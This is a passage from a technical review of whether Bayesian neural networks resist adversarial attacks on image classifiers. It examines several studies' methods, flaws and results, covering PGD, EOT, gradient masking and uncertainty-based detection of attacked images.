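Uchendu and colleagues do not give the step size for PGD. If it was 0.004, about one level of an 8-bit image, ten steps could move a colour value by at most 0.04. The ten-step attack would then be no stronger at ε = 0.07 than at ε = 0.04.

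Their printed formula for PGD also contains an error. Uchendu and colleagues write the projection as

$$x^{t+1} = \text{clip}\big(x^{t+1},\; x^{t}-\varepsilon,\; x^{t}+\varepsilon\big)$$

which keeps each value within ε of the *previous* step instead of the original image. If a single step is smaller than ε, this limit has no effect. With steps of 0.01, a colour value could move by 0.4 in 40 steps, whatever the stated ε. In that case, accuracy would hardly depend on ε unless the step size also grew with it, but the reported accuracies fall as ε rises. The formula is therefore probably a misprint that the code did not share. If the code did contain it, the attack was stronger than stated, so the error cannot explain why networks survived.

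### Accuracy on clean and attacked images

VGG had the highest accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, 87.7%, and BDAV had the highest on aircraft, 58.6%. Uchendu and colleagues plot the accuracies under attack and describe them in words, but include no table of values, so they give no exact size for most of the gaps.

On CIFAR-10, BNN-DenseNet was more accurate under attack than VGG, DenseNet and BayesianVGG. The curves of the two adversarially trained networks crossed at ε = 0.03, the radius of the attacks both had trained on, and BDAV did better than Adv-DenseNet only above that point. Random weights therefore gave no advantage within the training radius, and at most a slight one at the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255, or 0.031.

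The gaps were larger on aircraft. BDAV was well ahead of Adv-DenseNet. Under every attack except ten-step ℓ2 PGD, at least one of BNN-DenseNet and BayesianVGG was well ahead of both undefended fixed-weight networks. Uchendu and colleagues call the differences significant, while Feng and colleagues call the claimed improvement marginal.

Requiring only that one of the BNNs do better is a lenient test. If the four undefended networks were equally robust and differed only by chance, one of the two BNNs would score highest half the time. Using several attacks doesn't solve this problem, because they are all run on the same trained networks, and a network from one lucky training run could score highest in every plot. Uchendu and colleagues report no repeated training runs.

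It is also surprising that BDAV was the most accurate of the six networks on clean aircraft images, because adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy. This suggests that the undefended networks were not well trained. BDAV was also more accurate than Adv-DenseNet before any attack, which may account for part of its lead under attack.

Uchendu and colleagues suggest that the clean accuracy of a BNN is a measure of its robustness. Fixed-weight networks, at least, can have high clean accuracy and almost no robustness. Feng and colleagues trained an undefended ResNet-18 that classified 93.5% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly but only 4.7% after 40 steps of PGD at ε = 8/255.

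### Signs that the attacks were weak

That ResNet-18 result makes another of Uchendu and colleagues' observations hard to explain. They write that VGG and DenseNet performed "reasonably" under attack on CIFAR-10 and badly on aircraft images, and conclude that an easy dataset can make a network seem robust. But PGD at these radii normally defeats an undefended network on CIFAR-10, so the attack was more likely not working properly. A fixed-weight network has no random weights to disturb the gradient, so an attack that fails against it probably also misses the image changes that would most damage a BNN's predictions.

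Several faults could have caused this, such as steps that were too small or fixed-weight networks so confident that their computed gradients were zero. Feng and colleagues found no released code for the study, so they could not check for errors like those they found in Carbone and colleagues' experiments.

Uchendu and colleagues stress that BDAV's accuracy falls slowly and linearly as ε increases. Noisy gradients can produce a similar pattern in a network that is no more robust. In the earlier example of single-sample PGD, noise left each colour value, on average, 66% of the way to the harmful limit. An attack with ε = 0.015 would then fall short by 0.005, and an attack with ε = 0.06 by 0.02. This shortfall grows with the radius, so the BNN appears to outperform the fixed-weight network at large radii. In Zimmermann's tests of Adv-BNN, averaging the gradients likewise lowered accuracy more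 at the larger radius.

The study stopped at ε = 0.07, but a larger ε would have provided a simple check of the attack. At ε = 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing.

### Expectation over transformation and its cost

Uchendu and colleagues included two EOT attacks, which average gradients and so should have settled whether noise was protecting the BNNs. They report that the BNNs were robust to these attacks as well. On CIFAR-10, the results were about the same as without EOT, and on aircraft the BNNs again did better than the fixed-weight networks.

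However, the study describes EOT as an average over changes to the image, such as a slight tilt. EOT was originally used that way, but against a BNN the attacker needs to average over draws of the *weights*. The study used an "ensemble size" of 30, which could mean 30 sampled networks, 30 altered copies of the image or both.

If the attack used altered copies, the result depends on how the code handled them. Thirty separate passes through the network would normally use 30 different draws of the weights, so the attack would average over the weights by accident. If the code put all 30 copies in one batch, they might share a single draw, and the attack would still follow one sampled network. The torchbnn package also has a "freeze" function that holds the noise fixed. Uchendu and colleagues do not say whether they used it, or how many sampled networks they averaged for each prediction.

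They also describe the objective of EOT as maximising the probability of the true class instead of a wrong one, which would help the classifier. As with the PGD formula, this error may be only in the text.

Even if the attack did average over 30 networks, the CIFAR-10 result may not show that random weights help. A BNN with very little noise would have the same accuracy with and without EOT, but its robustness could not come from the noise. Uchendu and colleagues suggest instead that BNNs withstand EOT because they are based on a mathematically justified principle. They do not explain how that principle would stop an attacker who knows the weight distribution.

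The EOT version of PGD took about 10 days on CIFAR-10 and 53 days on aircraft. Each attacked image needs 40 × 30 = 1,200 forward and backward passes, compared with 40 for ordinary PGD. Uchendu and colleagues think this running time is important to consider, but it is mostly a problem for testing, since an evaluation has to attack a whole test set. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so ten days comes to about 86 seconds per image. If the ten days covered several networks and radii, each attack took even less time. An attacker who wants to fool a classifier with one image can easily wait that long.

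### Calibration

Uchendu and colleagues also measured calibration, which is how well a network's confidence matches its accuracy. If a network is well calibrated, it is right about 60% of the time when it gives its chosen class a probability of 0.6. They sorted the predictions on clean images into ten bins by confidence and compared the average confidence in each bin with the accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of images in each bin:

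$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{10} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|$$

The maximum calibration error (MCE) is the largest gap in any bin. Suppose a network's 100 predictions fall into two bins. The first holds 60 predictions with an average confidence of 0.95, of which 85% are right. The second holds 40 with an average confidence of 0.65, of which 60% are right. The gaps are 0.10 and 0.05, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08 and the MCE is 0.10.

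BNN-DenseNet was almost perfectly calibrated, and it and BayesianVGG needed less correction than the other networks. BDAV was somewhat overconfident. Its ECE was higher than BNN-DenseNet's, and one or both of its errors were sometimes slightly higher than Adv-DenseNet's. Random weights thus improved calibration in the undefended networks, but not reliably in the adversarially trained ones.

These measurements support the claim that variational BNNs can estimate uncertainty on clean images better than fixed-weight networks. Uchendu and colleagues also treat calibration as a measure of robustness, arguing that less overconfident networks are less likely to be fooled. But calibration can change without any change in robust accuracy. Suppose a two-class network favours one class by a logit gap of 4, which gives that class a probability of 0.98. Dividing all logits by 2 lowers the probability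 to 0.88 and may improve calibration, but the predicted class stays the same for every image, so the same changes to an image still fool the network. Calibration and robustness also ranked the networks differently in the study's CIFAR-10 results, where BDAV withstood large attacks best but was less well calibrated than BNN-DenseNet.

### The opposite finding about plain BNNs

The result for BNN-DenseNet contradicts Liu and colleagues less than it seems to. They found that a variational BNN without adversarial training was no more robust than an undefended fixed-weight network, but they tested variational VGG networks on CIFAR-10. The nearest equivalent in the later study is BayesianVGG. Uchendu and colleagues report that BNN-DenseNet did better than BayesianVGG on CIFAR-10, but they do not claim that BayesianVGG did better than VGG.

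The researchers attribute the difference to DenseNet, whose dense connections they believe give some robustness that Bayesian inference then amplifies. Testing this would require comparing the gain from random weights in DenseNet with the gain in VGG, with everything else kept the same. Their VGG networks used different optimisers, so the study cannot separate the effects of design and training.

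Liu and colleagues' finding is the more reliable of the two. Weak attacks could produce a false advantage for BNN-DenseNet but are unlikely to hide a real one. Liu and colleagues' transfer attacks also support their finding, and Uchendu and colleagues did not run an equivalent test.

Their study shows that BNN-DenseNet classified more images correctly than DenseNet under these attacks, and that BDAV outperformed Adv-DenseNet in most of the tests. Whether these leads would hold under a stronger attack is unknown. The BDAV result deserves more weight than the BNN-DenseNet result because BDAV and Adv-DenseNet share a design, an optimiser and a training attack. However, on CIFAR-10 BDAV led only outside the training radius.

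### Traffic signs and satellite images

Pang and colleagues chose datasets related to driverless cars and aerial surveillance. The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB) has 43 classes of road sign, with 39,209 training images and 12,630 test images. PlanesNet consists of small satellite images, and the classifier has to decide whether each contains an aircraft.

All the networks followed the VGG-16 design, and none had adversarial training. Some BNNs had random weights in every layer, while others had them only in the final layers, which classify the image from features the earlier layers extract. The researchers trained the BNNs with Bayes by Backprop and several related methods, including Flipout, which makes the weight noise nearly independent across the images in a batch. They list variational inference as a separate method, although Bayes by Backprop is a form of it.

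They classed five of their eight attacks as white-box: PGD, FGSM, BIM, C&W and DeepFool. BIM is PGD without the random starting point. C&W and DeepFool look for the smallest change that causes an error instead of working within a fixed ε. For PGD, FGSM and BIM, ε was 0.10 or 0.15, about three and five times the usual CIFAR-10 limit. The table shows the results at ε = 0.10 for networks trained with Bayes by Backprop, averaged over five runs. The third column gives the largest change to any colour value, averaged over the images.

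| Dataset | Attack | Largest change | Fixed-weight | BNN, all layers | BNN, final layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | None | – | 96.3% | 97.3% | 96.9% |
| | PGD | 0.056 | 2.4% | 78.8% | 76.5% |
| | FGSM | 0.071 | 28.8% | 60.0% | 57.1% |
| | BIM | 0.049 | 28.4% | 69.3% | 66.7% |
| | C&W | 0.001 | 83.8% | 95.8% | 95.4% |
| | DeepFool | 0.283 | 4.0% | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| PlanesNet | None | – | 98.2% | 96.5% | 98.7% |
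| | PGD | 0.068 | 1.8% | 28.4% | 22.6% |
| | FGSM | 0.086 | 45.4% | 58.5% | 59.7% |
| | BIM | 0.061 | 13.5% | 41.0% | 38.7% |
| | C&W | 0.005 | 68.2% | 89.7% | 91.6% |
| | DeepFool | 0.349 | 43.8% | 48.5% | 61.9% |

The BNNs were more than 70 percentage points more accurate than the fixed-weight network under PGD attacks on traffic-sign images. Pang and colleagues concluded that BNNs are remarkably robust, especially to white-box attacks that limit how much the image can change.

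Only the fixed-weight network faced a white-box attack. Pang and colleagues used that network to compute the attacked images, then gave the same images to all the BNNs. The BNNs therefore faced transfer attacks, which used no information about the BNNs' weights. Pang and colleagues say in their abstract that the attacks targeted a deterministic network, but they still refer to white-box attacks in their conclusion.

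Images made to attack one network usually have less effect on any other, whether or not its weights are random. To show that random weights caused the difference, the study would have needed to test a second, separately trained fixed-weight network on the same images. It had no such control, so the BNNs may have done better simply because they were not the network the images were made to attack. Two patterns in the results support this explanation.

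Random weights in the final layers protected almost as well as random weights throughout. Pang and colleagues took this to mean that a random classifier on top of fixed features is enough, which would reduce the computation BNNs need. However, one would expect the same result if the amount of randomness hardly mattered.

The other is that, on traffic signs, PGD was far more effective than FGSM against the fixed-weight network but less effective than FGSM against the BNNs. PGD's extra steps probably exploited details that other networks did not share, as in Däubener and colleagues' attack on the posterior-mean network. The same explanation fits C&W, which had almost no effect on the BNNs. Its changes average about 0.001, a quarter of one level in an 8-bit image, and are just large enough to fool the network it attacks.

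The transferred images still set an upper limit on the BNNs' robustness, because a white-box attacker could use them too. On PlanesNet, PGD reduced the BNNs' accuracy to 28.4% and 22.6%, well below the 50% expected from random guessing between two classes. Liu and colleagues' measure of transfer, ρ, was at least 0.7 on PlanesNet, not far from the 0.85 they had found on CIFAR-10. On GTSRB, the lower limit on ρ is only about 0.2, and computing the actual value would require a direct attack on the BNNs.

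### Zero gradients in the fixed-weight network

The table also suggests that gradient masking affected the fixed-weight network. FGSM changes every colour value by the full ε unless the gradient for that value is zero or the value reaches the end of the scale. The largest change in almost any image should therefore be 0.10, but on GTSRB it averaged only 0.071. This would happen if the gradient was exactly zero for about 29% of the images, so that the attack left them unchanged.

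The fixed-weight network classified 28.8% of the images correctly after FGSM and 28.4% after BIM. BIM starts from the original image and would stay there if the gradient were zero. PGD, which starts from a random nearby point, reduced accuracy to 2.4%. On PlanesNet, the same calculation gives 14% as the share of untouched images, and accuracy after BIM was 13.5%. Raising ε to 0.15 hardly changed accuracy under BIM on either dataset, as one would expect if the images still classified correctly were ones that the attack never altered.

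If this explanation is right, the BNNs' accuracy under FGSM and BIM includes many images that the attacks left unchanged. On GTSRB, these images would account for about 28 of the 60 percentage points that the fully random BNN scored under FGSM, and its accuracy on the images that FGSM changed would be about 45%.

PGD also changed the images less than the limit, ε, allowed. When Pang and colleagues raised ε from 0.10 to 0.15 on traffic signs, the average largest change rose only from 0.056 to 0.061, perhaps because the steps were too few or too small. The attack on the BNNs was therefore weaker than the stated limit suggests, and it was also designed for another network.

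Pang and colleagues leave open whether the improvement comes from Bayesian inference or from the general benefits of an ensemble, and propose testing attacks designed for BNNs. Feng and colleagues found no released code for this study either.

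## The 2024 re-test of accuracy and of rejection by uncertainty

Feng and colleagues tested BNNs trained in four different ways against a strong attack computed on the BNNs themselves, which neither of the 2021 comparisons had clearly done for a variational BNN. Under 40 steps of mean-prediction PGD, the BNNs did no better than fixed-weight networks. Feng and colleagues also tested a system that withholds its answer when the network is uncertain. Most of the BNNs failed that test too, although those trained with HMC did better than the rest.

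None of these networks had adversarial training, so the benchmark tests whether random weights alone protect a classifier. It does not test whether they add protection when combined with adversarial training.

### Four inference methods against fixed weights

The four methods are HMC, Monte Carlo dropout, weight-space VI and function-space VI. Weight-space VI is Bayes by Backprop with independent Gaussian weights. Function-space VI is a newer method. Its KL penalty compares the sampled networks with the prior by their outputs rather than directly by their weights. Feng and colleagues regard the method as the state of the art for uncertainty estimates.

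The re-test used a small four-layer convolutional network and the much larger ResNet-18. The perturbation limits were the usual ones in robustness research: ε = 0.3 for MNIST, 0.1 for Fashion-MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. The attacker averaged over 10 sampled networks at each step, and the defender averaged over 100 for each prediction. Each cell of the table gives the accuracy in percent on clean images, after FGSM and after PGD, in that order.

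| Design | Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | HMC | 99.26 / 21.44 / 0.57 | 92.33 / 32.79 / 6.73 | – |
| | Monte Carlo dropout | 99.39 / 10.19 / 0.52 | 93.04 / 18.45 / 5.37 | – |
| | Weight-space VI | 99.21 / 2.60 / 0.64 | 92.58 / 13.95 / 5.50 | – |
| | Function-space VI | 99.27 / 41.94 / 0.60 | 92.58 / 23.93 / 5.45 | – |
| | Fixed-weight | 99.34 / 37.18 / 1.10 | 92.27 / 34.73 / 8.02 | – |
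| ResNet-18 | Monte Carlo dropout | 99.39 / 10.19 / 5.20 | 94.27 / 7.58 / 4.40 | 94.12 / 26.45 / 4.23 |
| | Weight-space VI | 99.59 / 2.07 / 0.36 | 94.22 / 16.86 / 4.32 | 94.75 / 37.17 / 5.25 |
| | Function-space VI | 99.58 / 6.45 / 0.39 | 93.62 / 28.23 / 4.60 | 93.48 / 43.85 / 5.18 |
| | Fixed-weight | 99.56 / 3.64 / 0.39 | 93.93 / 11.12 / 4.64 | 93.46 / 23.95 / 4.74 |

Under PGD on CIFAR-10, the weight-space VI network had 5.25% accuracy and the fixed-weight network had 4.74%. The published spread for the VI network is ±2.27 points, more than four times that difference. With the small network, the fixed-weight version was slightly more accurate under PGD than every BNN on both datasets.

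The MNIST figures for dropout in ResNet-18 probably result from a copying error. Clean accuracy and accuracy under FGSM are the same as for the small network, and 5.20% looks like 0.52% with the decimal point moved.

### Why FGSM gives the wrong ranking

Under FGSM, the same two CIFAR-10 networks had accuracies of 37.17% (the BNN) and 23.95%, so testing with FGSM alone would have suggested a 13-point advantage for random weights. But PGD uses the same perturbation limit, and its results show that FGSM missed an adversarial example within that limit for at least 32% of the test images on the BNN. FGSM takes a single large step, which can overshoot and end at a point where the loss is low again.

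Accuracy after FGSM thus depends partly on the curvature of the loss around an image. This curvature varies between networks for reasons unrelated to robustness, so the FGSM rankings in the table are erratic. In the small network on MNIST, accuracy was 35 points lower with weight-space VI than with fixed weights. Function-space VI had the highest accuracy in that network, 41.94%, but only 6.45% in ResNet-18 on the same images.

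Even the accuracy left after PGD may not be real robustness. In 19 of the 22 combinations of network and dataset, it lies between 72% and 100% of the network's error rate on clean images. The weight-space VI network on CIFAR-10, for example, misclassified 5.25% of clean images and classified 5.25% of attacked images correctly. An attack would produce this pattern if it pushed every image away from the network's predicted class instead of the true class, because misclassified images would then often move into the right class. Feng and colleagues say that they used the predicted label in a related attack, described below, but do not say so for this one. If they used it here, nearly all the remaining "robust" images are ones that the network got wrong before the attack, and the true robust accuracy of both kinds of network is close to zero. Feng and colleagues also believe that a better-tuned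 attack would bring the BNNs' accuracy close to zero.

Nearly every undefended network fails at the standard limits, so tests at those limits could miss a real advantage of BNNs against smaller changes. Feng and colleagues therefore repeated the attacks at smaller values of ε, varying the prior variance, learning rate, weight decay and length of training. Robust accuracy at small ε changed a lot with these settings and with the random seed, and the BNNs had no marked advantage over the fixed-weight networks. A study that compares one network of each kind at a small ε can therefore show either kind ahead by chance.

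It is unclear how much noise the variational networks contained after training. The dropout rate was 0.1 and the prior variance for weight-space VI was 1, but these settings do not determine how wide the trained weight distributions were. The benchmark tested BNNs under ordinary settings, and forcing more noise into the weights might give a different result.

### Spectral regularisation

Feng and colleagues also re-tested a method meant to make variational BNNs more robust without adversarial training. Zhang, Hua and colleagues (2021) proposed it in *Robust Bayesian Neural Networks by Spectral Expectation Bound Regularization*. They accepted that the idealised conditions behind the cancelling-gradients theorem almost never hold in practice, so they added a penalty that limits how far a change in the image can move the network's output.

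The penalty uses the spectral norm of a weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any input. For one layer with random weights W and activation function f, Zhang and colleagues show that a change ξ in the input satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_W\,\big\|f(W(x+\xi)+b)-f(Wx+b)\big\| \;\le\; \mathrm{Lip}(f)\;\mathbb{E}\|W\|_2\;\|\xi\|$$

where Lip(f) is the Lipschitz constant of the activation function, at most 1 for the usual choices.

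Estimating this average by sampling many matrices is slow, so Zhang and colleagues penalise an upper bound on it instead. The bound is the sum of the spectral norm of the matrix of means and several terms that grow with the standard deviations of the weights. Using the bound reduced the time for one pass through the training data from 1,655 seconds to 411.

The penalty therefore shrinks the noise as well as the means. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for a single linear layer, a training step with the penalty leaves model uncertainty no higher than a step without it, and they present this as another reason to expect robustness. If the method works, it does so by making the network smoother and less random. The idea for the penalty came from fixed-weight networks, where researchers had already penalised the spectral norm.

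In the published results, the penalty looked very effective against FGSM, raising the accuracy of a fully connected BNN on MNIST from 8.97% to 43.69% at ε = 0.16. Under PGD, accuracy rose only from 4.20% to 9.54%.

Feng and colleagues found that the attack code followed the gradient of a single randomly drawn network and used a PGD step size that was far too large. They give the step size as 10,000, but the line of code they print has 100,000. Either value has the same effect, because any step larger than 2ε moves a pixel from one end of its permitted range to the other. The attack could therefore never test a value in between, and all 15 steps were in effect full-sized FGSM steps. The corrected version used the mean prediction and steps of ε/10. The table gives accuracy on MNIST, and its last two columns come from a network that Feng and colleagues trained using the released code.

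| ε | Attack | No penalty, as published | Penalty, as published | Penalty, original attack rerun | Penalty, corrected attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | FGSM | 8.97% | 43.69% | 44.23% | 24.04% |
| 0.16 | PGD | 4.20% | 9.54% | 11.38% | 4.22% |
| 0.3 | FGSM | 5.06% | 24.54% | 25.30% | 8.63% |
| 0.3 | PGD | – | – | 3.64% | 0.04% |

The corrected attack defeats the regularised network, but Feng and colleagues did not run it on a network without the penalty. The penalty may still have helped a little, since the corrected attack would presumably also have lowered the unregularised network's 4.20%. Any gain is at most about four points under PGD at ε = 0.16.

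Zhang and colleagues also combined the penalty with adversarial training. Adversarial training alone raised accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.16 from 4.20% to 40.05%, and adding the penalty raised it to 40.66%. At ε = 0.04, adding the penalty lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points. These results come from the original attack, so the absolute figures are probably too high, but even under that attack the penalty added very little to adversarial training.

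### Advice for testing a Bayesian network

From these audits Feng and colleagues drew up a set of recommendations for anyone who tests a BNN:

- Attack the loss of the mean prediction, not the average loss of the sampled networks.
- Check that the attack software does not apply softmax a second time to probabilities.
- Switch normalisation layers to their test setting, but leave on everything that is meant to be random, such as dropout.
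- Check throughout the attack that the gradients do not vanish.
- Raise ε and see whether the network eventually fails. If it holds out, look for gradient masking and attack a fixed-weight network with weights from the posterior.
- If PGD fails, try AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks that need no tuning by hand.
- Attack whatever the system uses to make its decision, including its uncertainty.

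Feng and colleagues did not use AutoAttack themselves because PGD was enough to defeat every BNN.

### Total and model uncertainty

The advice to attack the uncertainty matters because many researchers value BNNs mainly for their uncertainty estimates. A system could use these estimates to decide when to withhold an answer or pass an image to a person.

The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy. For class probabilities p₁ to p_K, it is

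$$H(p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k$$

which is zero when one class has probability 1 and highest when all classes are equally likely. Total uncertainty is the entropy of the mean prediction. It splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} \;=\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} H\big(p^{(s)}\big)}_{\text{data}} \;+\; \underbrace{I(y;\,w)}_{\text{model}}$$

Data uncertainty is the average entropy of the individual networks' predictions. It is high for an ambiguous image, such as a digit halfway between 1 and 7. Model uncertainty is the rest of the total uncertainty, and it measures how much the sampled networks disagree. Formally, it is the mutual information between the label and the weights, or how much one would expect to learn about the weights from the label.

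Suppose two networks both give "cat" a probability of 0.5. The total uncertainty is 0.69 nats, all of it data uncertainty. If one network instead gives "cat" 0.9 and the other 0.1, the mean prediction and the total uncertainty stay the same. But each network has an entropy of only 0.33, so the remaining 0.37 is model uncertainty. A fixed-weight network makes only one prediction, so its model uncertainty is always zero.

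### The claim that uncertainty exposes attacked images

Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, argued that detectors should use model uncertainty rather than total uncertainty. They hypothesised that adversarial images lie off the data manifold, where the training data do not constrain the network, so sampled networks should disagree there. Total uncertainty should also rise, but it is high for ambiguous ordinary images too, so a detector based on it would raise false alarms.

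Several earlier detectors used the variance of the class probabilities across sampled networks, with little justification. Smith and Gal showed that this variance is proportional to the leading term in a series expansion of the model uncertainty, which could explain why it had seemed to work.

They used Monte Carlo dropout and tested it on MNIST and on photographs of cats and dogs. When they mapped a dropout network's uncertainty across a space of generated digits, they found gaps where uncertainty was still low despite being far from the training data. They proposed combining several dropout networks to fill these gaps.

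They point out a more serious problem with their own argument. Neither part of the total uncertainty can be negative, so model uncertainty can never exceed the total. An attack that makes the mean prediction very confident therefore forces model uncertainty to be low too. With two classes, cats and dogs, lowering the probability of the true class to 0.01 raises the other to 0.99. Total uncertainty is then 0.056 nats, and model uncertainty can be no higher. By comparison, a clean image that the network classifies with a probability of 0.9 has a total uncertainty of 0.33 nats. So an attacker who wants only a wrong label may get low uncertainty without aiming for it.

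Smith and Gal reported that model uncertainty helped to detect attacked photographs. Feng and colleagues examined the code for the cats-and-dogs experiment and found three faults.

One problem concerned batch normalisation, which rescales the output of each unit. In training it uses the mean and variance of the current batch of images, but in testing it should use stored values. The code left it in training mode while evaluating clean, attacked and noisy images separately. The statistics of a batch could therefore show which kind of image it contained, information that a deployed system would not have.

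Another fault affected the noisy images, which served as a control. A useful detector should flag attacked images but accept images with harmless random noise of the same size as the attack's changes. Pixel values covered a range of about 255, but the code clipped the noisy images to between 0 and 1. This removed most of the picture and made the noisy images nearly identical, so the network had very little model uncertainty about them. The detector accepted the noisy images and rejected both the clean and the attacked ones, which made it look much better than it was.

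The code also applied softmax twice, which weakened the attack.

Feng and colleagues corrected the faults and repeated the ten-step PGD attack at ε = 10/255. Rejecting the most uncertain images no longer raised accuracy on the rest, so the detector did no better than random rejection. Model uncertainty did no better than total uncertainty. They then built a stronger attack, which first makes the network misclassify the image with dropout switched off, then takes 40 steps to lower the BNN's uncertainty. This attack reduced accuracy to 2% and also evaded the detector.

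The code that Feng and colleagues print has one dropout layer, just before the final layer of a ResNet-50. All the earlier layers had fixed weights, so the sampled networks differed only in how they combined the same features. This left little room for their predictions to differ, so the experiment may be weak evidence about BNNs with random weights throughout. Feng and colleagues tested such BNNs in their own benchmark.

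### How to score rejection

Feng and colleagues score a detector by its average selective accuracy. They mix equal numbers of clean and attacked images, reject the most uncertain ones and measure the accuracy on the rest. They repeat this for rejection rates from 0% to 99% and average the results.

If the network gets every clean image right and every attacked image wrong, its accuracy without rejection is 50%. A perfect detector rejects all the attacked images first, so accuracy reaches 100% once half the images have been rejected. The worst possible detector rejects the clean images first, so accuracy falls to zero at the same point. Random rejection leaves accuracy at 50% throughout. Feng and colleagues give the averages as 87.5% for the best case, 50% for random rejection and 12.5% for the worst.

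The best-case and worst-case values assume that accuracy changes linearly as images are rejected, which isn't quite right. After a perfect detector has rejected 25 of 100 images, 50 of the remaining 75 are clean, so accuracy is 67%, not 75%. The exact limits are 84.7% and 15.3%. The published results agree better with these limits, since the lowest figure in the benchmark is 15.15% and several others are within 0.1 points of 15.3%.

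The score also depends on how many attacked images the network still classifies correctly. With HMC on MNIST, FGSM left 21% of the images correctly classified, so even random rejection would score about 60%. Scores under FGSM can therefore look good partly because the attack failed to change the label of some images.

### Attacking the label and the uncertainty

To get past a detector that rejects uncertain inputs, an attack must change the predicted class and keep the uncertainty low. Feng and colleagues first take 40 PGD steps to change the class, then 40 more to lower the total uncertainty of the mean prediction while keeping every pixel within ε of its original value. Both stages use the network's own prediction as the label, so the attacker does not need to know the true class. In their trials, this two-stage attack worked better than 80 steps aimed at accuracy alone or at a weighted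 sum of the two goals.

They also tested the detection of images from outside the training classes, a situation they call semantic shift. Half the images came from the dataset the network was trained on and half from another: Fashion-MNIST for networks trained on MNIST, MNIST for those trained on Fashion-MNIST, and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, for those trained on CIFAR-10. Any answer to an image from the other dataset counted as wrong. The attacker altered only these images, to make the network more certain about them.

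The published results table confusingly labels its left-hand columns "selective prediction" and its right-hand columns "average selective accuracy", with a caption that mentions only semantic shift. Both groups report average selective accuracy, but for different tasks, which can be identified from their contents. The left-hand group includes the two-stage attack, which Feng and colleagues used only for the detection of attacked images, and its scores without an attack are close to 100%, as expected when every test image is clean. The right-hand group's scores without an attack are between 75% and 84%, which fits a test set in which half the images are foreign and the best possible score is 84.7%. The table below separates the two tasks, with MNIST and Fashion-MNIST results for the small network and CIFAR-10 results for ResNet-18.

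| Dataset | Method | Attacked images: FGSM | Attacked images: PGD | Attacked images: two-stage | Foreign images: no attack | Foreign images: PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | HMC | 86.67% | 63.16% | 60.16% | 83.92% | 47.16% |
| | Monte Carlo dropout | 83.33% | 24.58% | 27.33% | 83.88% | 20.01% |
| | Weight-space VI | 74.98% | 35.28% | 20.28% | 83.92% | 18.03% |
| | Function-space VI | 88.53% | 38.79% | 17.52% | 84.10% | 15.45% |
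| Fashion-MNIST | HMC | 76.22% | 47.73% | 41.30% | 77.57% | 45.14% |
| | Monte Carlo dropout | 75.31% | 31.92% | 28.89% | 77.14% | 21.40% |
| | Weight-space VI | 62.03% | 30.68% | 24.92% | 75.26% | 16.81% |
| | Function-space VI | 69.59% | 30.94% | 24.17% | 76.75% | 15.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | Monte Carlo dropout | 76.97% | 22.85% | 19.73% | 77.51% | 15.31% |
| | Weight-space VI | 82.38% | 19.78% | 19.89% | 79.16% | 15.33% |
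| | Function-space VI | 85.16% | 20.82% | 20.09% | 80.54% | 15.24% |

Ordinary PGD, which targets only the label, already brought every variational network below 40%. The networks were more certain about the attacked images than about the clean ones, so the detector rejected mostly clean images. Smith and Gal had described this side effect. On CIFAR-10, the second stage of the attack could add almost nothing.

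FGSM again gave the opposite impression because it did not make the networks more certain about attacked images than about clean ones. Rejecting uncertain images therefore still raised accuracy, and a test with FGSM alone would have supported the claim that BNNs can detect attacks.

The BNNs did just as badly at detecting foreign images under attack. Without an attack, they all recognised most of these images as unfamiliar, which supports the usual case for using BNNs. Under PGD, weight-space and function-space VI came within three points of the worst possible score on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and Monte Carlo dropout came within seven. All three methods got the worst possible score on CIFAR-10.

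A detector based on model uncertainty would probably not have done much better. Feng and colleagues used total uncertainty throughout because they had found no advantage in using model uncertainty. *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (2024) reports that measures of total and data uncertainty best separated attacked images from clean ones under FGSM, while measures of model uncertainty did so under PGD. But an attack that brings total uncertainty close to zero also brings model uncertainty down, so it would defeat a detector based on either.

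Feng and colleagues reject the view, held by some researchers, that detection is an easier goal than correct classification. They cite a 2022 result by Tramèr that a reliable detector could in principle be turned into a robust classifier, though this would take an impractical amount of computation. A strong claim about detection therefore needs as much evidence as a strong claim about robust accuracy.

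### Attacks that change only the uncertainty

An attacker may also want the network to be *uncertain* about ordinary images, so that the system refuses to answer. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* tests attacks in both directions. The attacker chooses a target G for the class probabilities and looks for a permitted image x′ whose mean prediction is as close to it as possible:

$$\min_{x'}\; \big\|\bar p(x') - G\big\|^2$$

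The target gives each of ten classes a probability of 0.1 to raise the uncertainty, or gives one class all the probability to lower it. The gradient of this objective is the product of two averages over the posterior: the difference between the mean prediction and the target, and the slope of the mean prediction. Estimating both from the same sampled networks would correlate the errors and make the product wrong on average, so the attack draws separate samples for each. A second version of the attack minimises the KL divergence between the target and the prediction.

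The researchers tried both versions on a very small variational BNN for MNIST, with two hidden layers of ten units. For foreign images they used notMNIST, which contains images of the letters A to J. They limited the Euclidean length of the change to 0.5, which is about 0.018 per pixel if spread evenly. The limit of 0.3 per pixel in the benchmark by Feng and colleagues allows a change about 17 times as long.

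Even so, the attack raised the network's uncertainty about digits so much that uncertainty became almost useless for telling digits from letters. Making the network certain about letters was harder, but at the full length of 0.5 the difference in uncertainty between the two nearly disappeared here too. When the system kept only the images it was most certain about, its accuracy fell sharply at every rejection rate.

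This network's posterior was a Gaussian that allows some correlation between weights, so the failure cannot be due entirely to the assumption in ordinary weight-space VI that weights are independent. But the network had only twenty hidden units, so its results are weak evidence about large image classifiers. The evidence from ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 is more relevant to large classifiers, although it covers only attacks that lower the uncertainty.

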